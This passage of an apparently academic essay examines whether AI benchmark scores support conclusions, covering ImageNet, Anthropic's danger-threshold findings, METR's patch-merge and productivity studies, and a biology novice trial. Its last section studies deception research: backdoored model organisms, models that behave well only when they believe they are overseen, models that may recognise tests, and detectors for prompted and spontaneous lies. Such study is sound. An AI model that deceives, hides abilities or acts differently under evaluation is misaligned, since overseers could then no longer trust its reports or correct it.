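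The philosopher Wendy Parker defended a similar idea about scientific models in *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020). She judges a model by whether it serves a given purpose for a given user, using a given method in given circumstances. For example, treating the ground as flat works for a surveyor measuring the area of a field, but not for a navigator planning a route across an ocean. A very accurate weather model is no help with tomorrow's forecast if it takes a week to run. Van Fraassen also appealed to the user, but to explain what makes a curve a record of deer rather than to judge whether the curve is good enough for a particular job.

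On this view, a score of 80 out of 100 on the coding benchmark might be adequate for choosing between two models that will draft short functions for a programmer to review, but it would not be adequate for deciding to let a model maintain a hospital's software unsupervised.

### From a score to a conclusion

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply Kane's account to machine learning. They write the inference as

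M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is the set of assumptions, and I is the conclusion. The measurement and the assumptions must together imply the conclusion, so any doubt about the assumptions carries over to it. Freiesleben argues elsewhere that this account does too little to explain what a capability is. Here, he and Zezulka use it only to explain how people justify conclusions, and they regard it as compatible with the causal account.

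Their procedure has four steps. Suppose a company wants to conclude from the coding benchmark that a model will correctly write about 80% of the functions its staff request. First, the company states this conclusion precisely. Second, it lists the conditions the conclusion depends on, such as that the staff's requests resemble the benchmark's. Third, it gathers evidence on each condition, perhaps by examining a month of requests. Fourth, if many of the requests involve large existing programs, it restricts the conclusion to short, self-contained functions. It then repeats the steps with the narrower conclusion.

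Most conclusions depend on generalising from the test items to unseen ones. For n items, the error on the test is

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to item i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for a difference between them. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R̂ is simply the share of wrong answers. The evaluator wants to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average penalty over the whole population of items.

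The test error is a good estimate of the expected error if there are enough items, they are drawn independently from a single distribution, and none of them influenced the model. These conditions are similar to Freiesleben's three conditions for capability benchmarks. Weaker conditions can also be enough. For example, the estimate can still be good if developers reuse a test set and adapt their models to earlier results, but the evaluator may then need many more items to be equally confident. Nobody can directly test whether the items are independent draws from one distribution, so the evaluator has to judge this from how the benchmark's makers collected them.

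### ImageNet and progress in image classification

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its best-known competition, a model had to choose among 1,000 classes and could make five guesses per image. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many researchers concluded from this that image classification in general had improved. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide that conclusion into three inferences.

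The first is from the test images to similar unseen images. The test set had roughly 100 images per class, or about 100,000 in total, so the standard error of a 3.57% error rate is only about 0.06 percentage points. A more serious concern was that researchers had spent years adapting their models to the same images. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to collect a new test set, and models did about 11% to 14% worse on it but kept the same ranking. The drop was smaller for newer models, whereas adaptation should have made it grow over time, so Recht's team attributed it to subtle differences in how they had collected the images.

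The second inference is from ImageNet to other image-classification benchmarks. Simon Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet models on other datasets and found that their ranking was almost unchanged. Other researchers built alternatives to ImageNet and found that accuracy dropped sharply but rankings stayed stable. This evidence comes from comparing benchmarks, so here the argument-based account relies on agreement between tests, as does the view that tests can be checked only against other tests.

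The last inference, from benchmarks to the task of classifying images, depends more on conceptual argument. ImageNet covers many kinds of object, but its makers gave each photograph only one label, even though about 20% have several plausible ones. Allowing a model five guesses partly makes up for this but produces odd results. If the label is "miniature schnauzer", a model that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" is marked correct. A model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, "Irish terrier", "mailbox" and "street sign" is marked wrong, even if the photograph shows a dog on a street.

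Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not about their error rates on other images. This is enough to show that the field made progress but not how much, so the nearly eightfold fall in the error rate does not mean models became eight times as good at image classification. When other researchers had experts list every suitable label for each image, the differences between models became smaller.

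### Concluding that something cannot be done

It is harder to infer an inability from poor results. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as school grades, from a survey of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for grades was 0.19. This result would show that such outcomes are inherently unpredictable only if the teams had come close to the best possible predictions and the survey had recorded the relevant facts. Later interviews showed that the survey had missed some, including one child's strong support from people outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept only that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor.

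A finding that an AI model has not reached a danger threshold has the same structure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1, the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. The executive summary gives two main reasons: Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and it still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic judges that these weaknesses limit Opus 5.5's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise.

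In the notation above, M is the set of test results and I is the conclusion that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2. The inference needs at least four assumptions:

| Assumption | Support in the executive summary |
|---|---|
| The tests cover the abilities that matter for the threshold | Mentions a portfolio of evaluations but does not list the tasks |
| The evaluators brought out the model's best performance | Describes no elicitation method for this finding |
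| The remaining weaknesses would prevent the model from replacing a human expert | Reports that weaknesses persist, but gives no results for human experts |
| Mythos 5.1 was itself below the threshold | Relies on Anthropic's earlier judgement |

The comparison between the two models has the most direct support, because Anthropic tested both. But modest differences can add up, so a developer that compared each model only with the previous one could pass a threshold without noticing. Anthropic's check for particular weaknesses partly guards against this. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on LessWrong, Anthropic was also not very confident in its earlier judgement that Mythos 5.1 made too many hard-to-catch mistakes to qualify.

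Showing that a model falls below a threshold can take fewer tests than showing that it reaches one. If the model lacks an ability that every route to the threshold requires, a good test of that ability is enough, but the evaluator must show that there is no other route. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi criticises Anthropic over a change in the wording of its threshold, which used to cover significant help to threat actors in general and now covers only whether a model can functionally substitute for scarce expertise. The newer wording gives evaluators a more definite question, but a model could stay below the threshold and still be dangerous in a way the wording leaves out.

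The summary gives the least support for elicitation. For a separate test of simulated influence campaigns, Anthropic used a version of the model with reduced safety training, which makes it less likely that a low score reflects refusals. The summary mentions no such version for the weapons finding. Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the model often seems to suspect it is being tested. Anthropic raised this as a problem for predicting behaviour, but it would also weaken the threshold finding if the model performed worse when suspicious.

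If the four assumptions were independent and each 90% likely to be true, there would be about a 66% chance that all of them were true. That is the probability that this argument works. The probability that Opus 5.5 is below the threshold could be higher, because the conclusion could still be right if one of the assumptions failed.

How strong the argument needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the finding is wrong, and that extra safeguards would cost C and prevent a loss of L if the finding is wrong. The safeguards are worth having if 0.05 × L is greater than C, or equivalently if the loss is more than 20 times the cost. The same evidence could therefore be strong enough to justify reporting that the model is probably below CB-2, but too weak to justify releasing it without the extra safeguards. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards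 it had already applied to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

### Whether the argument can be settled

Critics object that tying validity to use makes it too broad for anyone ever to establish. Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions for basing a decision on a score include fairness across groups of people and no harmful effects on the wider system. Each new use needs a new argument, and someone can always question another assumption. On Borsboom's account, by contrast, a thermometer is valid if temperature causes its readings, however people use them.

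Defenders can reply that the parts of the argument can be assessed separately. Whether ImageNet's ranking carries over to new photographs does not depend on whether anyone should use image classifiers in policing. Freiesleben and Zezulka make the same distinction, noting that an interpretation of a score can be correct even when a particular use of the score is unjustified. Evaluators can also reuse the evidence for one part in many arguments and concentrate on whichever part looks weakest.

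I find this reply convincing for narrow claims, but people often want capability scores because they cannot test a model for every use. A company that buys a coding model may not know what its staff will ask for next year. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that a capability score has to be informative about a wide range of tasks. To justify such a score, they require a theory of the capability and of its relations to others, and they admit that this condition is easier to state than to meet. A score meant for broad use therefore still raises the question of what the test measures.

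A second objection is that a claim of usefulness must be checked against results. An energy company that chooses a weather model based on its benchmark score can later compare the forecasts with the actual wind and sunshine. Outcome studies do the same for AI models. However, a catastrophe would most clearly refute a finding that a model is below a danger threshold, so evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence.

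The main reply is that people can at least test a bounded claim. Salaudeen and colleagues contrast two conclusions from a model's good score on olympiad problems. The first is that the model can answer the linear algebra questions in a textbook, which anyone can check by giving it the questions. The second is that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, which no single test could settle. A benchmark that fails to measure reasoning may still support the first conclusion.

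Anthropic also makes a bounded claim about AI research in the Opus 5.5 card. It reports that its internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this. One external tester, METR (2026), had 10 business days of access for its capability tests and used five tasks. METR did not intend its work to verify compliance with any threshold, so the agreement is fairly weak support.

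In a separate 11-week investigation that ended in late October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data. It found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase over the old rate, it multiplied the pace by 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. The interval would be 1.4 to 2.4, without counting the uncertainty about the 80%.

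These figures do not refute Anthropic's claim, partly because they include unreleased models that Anthropic finished training after Opus 5.5's release or shortly before it. But METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" already appeared to have been crossed. Because Anthropic had named a figure, people could use METR's results to argue about whether Anthropic was right.

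METR still had to rely on benchmarks to measure the pace, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate real improvement. Outsiders also cannot examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

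## Whether scores predict results outside the test

A company that chose a coding model for its benchmark score can later check how much of the model's code its engineers kept. Because the engineers did not write the benchmark, their decisions could serve as an independent reference for testing the benchmark's criterion validity.

Scores have criterion validity if they predict outcomes that evaluators did not produce. This would give people a reason to trust a benchmark besides its agreement with another benchmark. Without it, agreement among tests may mean only that the tests resemble each other. Whether scores have criterion validity therefore matters most to the view that tests can be checked only against other tests and theory. Zhu's predictive test cannot settle this, because it used benchmarks to predict another benchmark.

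### Patches that pass tests and patches that people merge

In March 2026, METR published a comparison of test results and maintainers' judgments of the same code. The code consisted of patches, or proposed changes to software, that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that runs a project's own tests. METR asked four maintainers of such projects to review 296 of these patches and decide whether they would merge each one into the software. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged, and they were not told who had written which patch.

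The maintainers reviewed AI patches only if they had passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. On average, the models' merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below their test score. But the maintainers merged only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68. This adjustment reduced the average gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and had a merge rate of about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

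The difference is larger when expressed as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes according to the tests and 8 minutes according to the maintainers. METR is confident that the tests overstate the time horizon, but not that models are improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard. The merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but this difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

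METR does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use. However, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the AI patches easier to accept.

The study also assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. METR checked this on 27 tasks and found one where the tests had rejected a good patch. With so few tasks, the true share of such cases could be as high as about 19%, so the check is consistent with OpenAI's finding of faulty tests in the same benchmark. If the tests wrongly reject many patches, the real gap is smaller than METR's estimate.

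### Checking the maintainers

Someone responsible for the project had originally accepted each of the 47 human patches, but the four maintainers rejected about a third of them. Evaluators who check a benchmark against merge decisions therefore also need to check how reliable those decisions are.

METR's error estimates leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. With 47 patches, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%. If the models' merge rate was 23%, the adjusted gap would be between about 16 and 30 points. The gap persists across this range, but its size is much less certain than a standard error of 2.7 suggests.

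The maintainers seem to have disagreed with the earlier decisions mainly about finishing touches. On average, they judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to acceptable. METR therefore tried a looser criterion, counting a patch as a success if it was more than 80% of the way to acceptable. The models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so strictness about details does not explain the whole gap.

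The adjusted gap also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer in the study, so the study cannot distinguish higher standards at pytest from an unusually strict reviewer.

The 68% only partly measures reliability, which is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same things agree. The human patches show how often maintainers reject a patch that a colleague accepted, but not how often they accept one that a colleague rejected. To measure both, METR would need at least two maintainers to independently review the same mix of good and bad patches.

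An unreliable criterion can make a good test look bad. The psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how large this effect is, provided that the errors in the two measurements are random and unrelated:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion).

Random errors in the test or the criterion lower the correlation between them by adding variation that the two don't share. Suppose the true correlation between a benchmark and the quality of a model's software is 0.8. If the benchmark has a reliability of 0.9 and the maintainers' decisions have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.54. An evaluator who ignored the unreliability would conclude that the benchmark accounts for 29% of the variation in quality (0.54²), when the true figure is 64% (0.8²).

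Conference reviewing is another common criterion, and one of the few whose reliability researchers have measured. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that in both 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers and that their decisions had a correlation of about 0.33. If that correlation is the reliability of a decision, even a perfect measure of a paper's merit would have a correlation of only √0.33, or about 0.58, with one committee's decisions.

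Using a language model as the judge does not necessarily help. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, cite a benchmark for industrial maintenance on which the reliability of an AI judge was 0.61, while human raters agreed with one another at 0.74 to 0.82 on the same 30 scenarios. (On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.)

An evaluator can also use Spearman's formula in reverse, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities to estimate the true correlation. This works only if she has good estimates of both reliabilities. If she put the criterion's reliability at 0.3 in the example above, she would get a true correlation of 1.04, which is impossible. The formula also doesn't correct for errors that everyone shares. If all maintainers disliked a harmless habit of AI models, such as writing long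 comments, their decisions could be highly reliable and still be a poor guide to whether the software works.

### Developers working with AI

An evaluator can avoid relying on reviewers by measuring how long work takes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Listing the tasks first mattered because developers with AI might otherwise split their work into smaller pieces and appear to finish more tasks.

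Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Outside economists had expected a 39% reduction, and outside machine learning researchers 38%. According to METR, the result was surprising partly because the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by themselves.

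*How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reported an earlier trial at a company, in which developers with AI were about 21% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that many earlier studies used artificial tasks, which need little knowledge of a particular project. The developers in their own study knew their projects very well and had to meet high standards, so there was less for AI to add. Their result does not show that AI slows down less experienced developers or those working on unfamiliar code.

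METR (2025) thought a more robust lesson was that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI". This matters when choosing a criterion, because a survey is the cheapest way to find out whether a model is useful. If the developers' estimates had been the criterion, the benchmark scores would have appeared to predict the outcome well.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, pointed the other way:

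| Trial | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers these later figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

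A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour, and AI halves the time for four of them but not the other six. AI then reduces the total time by 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial includes only seven tasks and finds a reduction of 7%, even though every measurement is accurate.

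*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated that developers were about 20% faster, but its author chose assumptions to favour a large effect. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models bring "material acceleration", but also calls the trial method unreliable. The trials therefore do not give a dependable number for checking newer benchmark scores. The method stopped working partly because developers had come to rely on AI, so such studies may become harder to run as models improve.

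### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, benchmarks inform decisions about whether a model could help someone cause harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading language models from three companies. The researchers chose these models for their scores on biology benchmarks, including some on which leading models had outperformed experts.

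The main outcome was the share of people who completed a central sequence of laboratory tasks within eight weeks. The researchers had assumed completion rates to decide how many people to recruit. They had also collected forecasts from specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
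| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The observed rates come from 5 successes among 76 people and 4 among 77. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by three quarters. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

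Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people completed the step with a language model than without one. In an unplanned analysis that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A study that recorded only who finished the whole sequence would have missed this progress.

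The trial measured how much the models added to what a novice could do with the internet, so it doesn't show that the benchmarks were wrong about what the models knew. A model may know more than an expert and still add little if the novice can learn the same things from a video. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial is evidence against using a benchmark score alone to predict how much a novice will gain, which is the prediction that matters most for safety.

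The trial used models from mid-2025, and both the models and people's skill in using them have changed since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

### Original authors as judges

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research, which has no answer key. They obtained the research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. For each question, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and computing for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

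Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agents could not look up the answer, and the judges had spent months on the same question. The judges gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with ideas similar to the authors' own but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One reviewer objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

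The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The study also covers only two papers and gives one set of scores for each, so it does not show how reliable the judges were. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the papers were unambiguously poor. They have released their materials, except those for the still unpublished paper, so that other specialists can judge.

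Existing tests had predicted the engineering part of the result fairly well. Agents had already beaten human experts at engineering tasks with a measurable goal, such as training a small language model efficiently. In this study, they repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, and needed human help with only one technical fault. Before the study, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The tests therefore predicted the engineering better than these specialists did, but the tests did not show whether the agents could judge when a research question had been answered.

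Outcomes can also show that a test underestimated a model. If an AI agent broke into a company's network, evaluators could check whether earlier security tests had shown it was capable of doing so. A low score would mean that the tests had left out something the agent could exploit or had failed to bring out its ability. If no break-ins occurred, that would be much weaker evidence that a model was safe, because perhaps nobody had asked it to attack anything.

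### Outcomes that are also tests

Some studies of criterion validity compare benchmarks only with other tests. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 models four well-known common-sense benchmarks, revised versions of those benchmarks, and eight other tasks that should also require common sense. One of the benchmarks was HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The other tasks included a false-belief test and a test of whether a model could follow physical changes in a story.

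Some of the benchmarks predicted these two tasks well. For example, scores on WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, had a correlation of 0.88 with scores on the false-belief task. For most other tasks, the correlations were weak or depended on how Gevers and Daelemans calculated the score. On average, a model's rank on a benchmark differed by six places from its rank on another task, a large difference among 23 models. A company that picked the top model on one of these benchmarks might well get one that is mediocre for its purpose.

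General ability may explain part of the agreement. When Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for model size, family and scores on unrelated benchmarks, no correlation remained statistically significant. But they also trained a statistical model on five families of language models and used it to predict the results of a sixth. Adding the common-sense scores improved these predictions considerably for the same two tasks, so those scores contained some useful information that size and the unrelated benchmarks did not.

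Unreliability could account for some of the weak correlations. One of the eight tasks, on interpreting what a speaker feels, had only 31 items, so luck would greatly affect its scores. But under Spearman's formula, unreliability cannot make a positive correlation negative. Models that did better on the common-sense benchmarks often did worse on a task about what a speaker implies without saying it, as scored by a measure that gives each type of answer equal weight. Random error in the task's scores does not explain this well.

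Cleaning up a benchmark did not generally make it a better predictor. Most revised versions ranked the models much as the originals had. The exception was a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, whose correlation with the false-belief task was only 0.35. This version was meant to remove shortcuts, so the original may have predicted the task partly because models could use the same shortcut on both. In that case, agreement between the original and the task would not be evidence of common sense.

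All eight tasks were tests in which the researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to a fixed set of answers. The models did not have to write a reply or deal with a person. The study therefore shows only how well common-sense scores predict scores on other tests. Gevers and Daelemans acknowledge that future work should look at results in real applications.

Patel and colleagues discuss a competition with public and hidden tasks in which 149 teams entered AI agents for industrial maintenance. On the planning track, the correlation between the public and hidden rankings was 0.69, for 20 teams. On the execution track it was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the 95% interval ran from −0.64 to 0.45. The planning result is good evidence that a public ranking can carry over to new tasks, and the execution result is too uncertain to show that it can't. Patel and colleagues propose ranking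 agents partly by how steady their results are on unfamiliar tasks, but have not yet tested whether this would lead to better choices of agent.

### Three explanations of a gap

A score may differ from an outcome because the test is invalid, because evaluators or users did not get the model's best performance, or because the outcome depends on people and institutions as well as the model. Each cause needs a different remedy, and all three probably contribute to the gap in METR's study of patches.

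Some patches passed the tests without fixing the fault, or while breaking other code, so those tests were not a valid measure of whether the model had repaired the software. Better tests would lower the models' scores and bring them closer to the merge rate. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) cites an example from another benchmark, where agents that did nothing passed 38% of the flight-booking tasks.

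Caban also argues that errors compound when an evaluation has several stages. If 70% of the useful information survives the choice of tasks, 80% survives the use of simulated customers and 75% survives the grading, then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, remains. Caban presents this as a rough bound, not a theorem. There is no agreed way to measure the three percentages, unlike the reliabilities in Spearman's formula, so the product is more useful for warning that information is lost than for correcting scores.

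Maintainers rejected other patches for their style or for not following the project's conventions. These rejections may be due to weak elicitation, since nobody gave the model comments and a chance to revise. An evaluator could test this by giving the same model the project's rules and one round of feedback. If the merge rate rose sharply, the original result would have understated what the model could do.

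Elicitation is harder to assess in the other studies. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and nearly all the same failures recurred, so it is less likely that a fault in the first set-up caused them. But both original agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, and a set-up that made them persist might have produced better research.

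In the biology trial, 40% of the people with language models never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so many of them may have missed useful advice. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at the one task where the researchers could test this. This is weak evidence that poor use was not the explanation, because people who were struggling may also have asked for more help. The models also often gave wrong answers on one task, and better questions might not have prevented this.

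The third explanation applies even if the test is valid and users bring out the model's best performance. A novice may receive correct advice but lack the manual skill to follow it, and a maintainer may reject a sound patch because the project has other plans. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 examples of systems with good scores that proved less useful in practice. One is a widely used hospital system for predicting sepsis, which missed 67% of sepsis cases despite strong results in its developer's validation. Mondal and Bhardwaj selected the examples to illustrate a problem, so the collection does not show how often good scores mislead. They want evaluators to measure how much a system changes what a person can do, including after the person stops using it.

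Popularity depends even more on things other than the model. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *AgentPulse*, scored 50 AI agents on published benchmarks and on measures of adoption such as downloads, and found a correlation of only 0.05 between the two. The correlation was low partly because they gave agents without published benchmark results a neutral score of 0.5 and gave products without public code or packages no credit for adoption. OpenAI Codex, for example, was second among 11 agents on SWE-bench Verified but received zero for adoption.

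Gao and colleagues combined benchmark scores with the tone of online comments and found that the combined measure had a correlation of 0.52 with the number of people who had bookmarked an agent's code. They do not report how much of that correlation came from the benchmarks, and favourable comments may themselves reflect popularity. Price, documentation and marketing would affect which agents people adopt even if the data were perfect, so a low correlation with adoption would be weak evidence that a benchmark fails to measure capability.

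The right outcome to measure depends on the claim being tested. To check whether a model can repair faults, an evaluator could give it feedback and then see whether the repaired software keeps working. To decide whether a particular team should buy the model, she could instead count how many of its patches the team merges and how long the reviews take, because the team's habits are part of what she needs to predict.

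## Whether checks hold for models that were not built for them or that recognise tests

Some outcomes come too late or are too dangerous to wait for. To find out whether a model would hide an ability or sabotage research, evaluators have to use methods that worked on planted cases or put the model in a simulated situation. Those methods help only if ordinary models resemble the planted cases in the ways that matter, and a simulation helps only if the model behaves there as it would elsewhere.

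### How planted behaviour differs from learned behaviour

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on examples that all concern one subject, whereas ordinary training covers a huge range of subjects. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this fine-tuning leaves a trace in the model's internal activity even when the model is processing text about something else. They ran 10,000 unrelated texts through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in its internal activity at each of the first five tokens. They translated this difference into words, and also added it to the model's activity while it wrote. For a model with planted false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and adding the difference made the model write about cakes in reply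 to an unrelated request.

With these results and five prompts to the model, an automated investigator identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 planted models. Without the results, it identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 prompts. But the broad fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace of this kind. A method could therefore do very well on planted models by detecting signs of narrow training that a naturally learned behaviour would lack.

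Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 released models, each with a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to buy a car. Training had damaged the models. Their conversation scores averaged 85.7% of the original model's, and they averaged 46.7% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. One model gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, which restored much of the lost quality. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, improved most on the models that had recovered most, so its failure on a damaged model may be due to the damage.

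In some models, the planted behaviour may barely be present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from the AuditBench collection against two conditions fixed in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and at a rate clearly more than 20 percentage points above an ordinary model's. Only seven passed. The other six may show the behaviour on different prompts, but an evaluator who found nothing in one of them could not tell whether her method or the planting had failed.

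### Prompted and spontaneous lies

Researchers can rarely test a method on both planted and natural cases, because they seldom have natural ones. *Propensities Please* (2026) presents a method for exposing models that behave well only when they believe someone is overseeing them. The researchers found no ordinary model that met their conditions, so they tested the method only on planted models.

Lying is an exception, because models sometimes deceive users without being told to. Researchers can also tell a model to deceive, so that they know which answers are meant to be lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports how one type of detector did on both kinds of lie. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the detector had an AUC of 0.98, meaning that it ranked a random lie above a random truthful answer 98% of the time. It was almost perfect on prompted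 lies, but at the threshold the researchers used, it flagged only 2% of spontaneous ones. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.94 and the detector flagged 9% of spontaneous lies.

A detector can score well overall despite such a failure if most of the lies are prompted. For example, a detector that is perfect on prompted lies and no better than chance on spontaneous ones will have an AUC of 0.98 if 4% of the lies are spontaneous (0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5). The paper does not treat the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies the detector missed were subtle. That is a fair defence, but natural cases may differ from planted ones in how subtle they are.

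*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found much better transfer using linear probes on Llama 3.1 70B. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Lies used to train the probe | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 100% | 89.3% |
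| Spontaneous | 98.0% | 93.4% |

The 89.3% is the best result from several places in the model and the text where Luikham could apply the probe. Probes trained on instructed lies could still detect spontaneous deception, but they did far worse when they also had to identify the type of lie. They then recognised 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of spontaneous omissions, compared with 92.5% and 77.1% for probes trained on spontaneous lies.

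The detector and the probes were tested on different lies, which may explain why one failed and the other mostly succeeded. Lies can differ in form as well as subtlety. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that models used a narrower range of tactics when they lied spontaneously than when they were instructed to lie. In one condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied 9.38% of the time when it had only an incentive and 87.50% of the time when instructed, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 53.12% to 85.94%. The instructed models also received a deceptive role and worked examples, so the instruction alone may not account for the difference.

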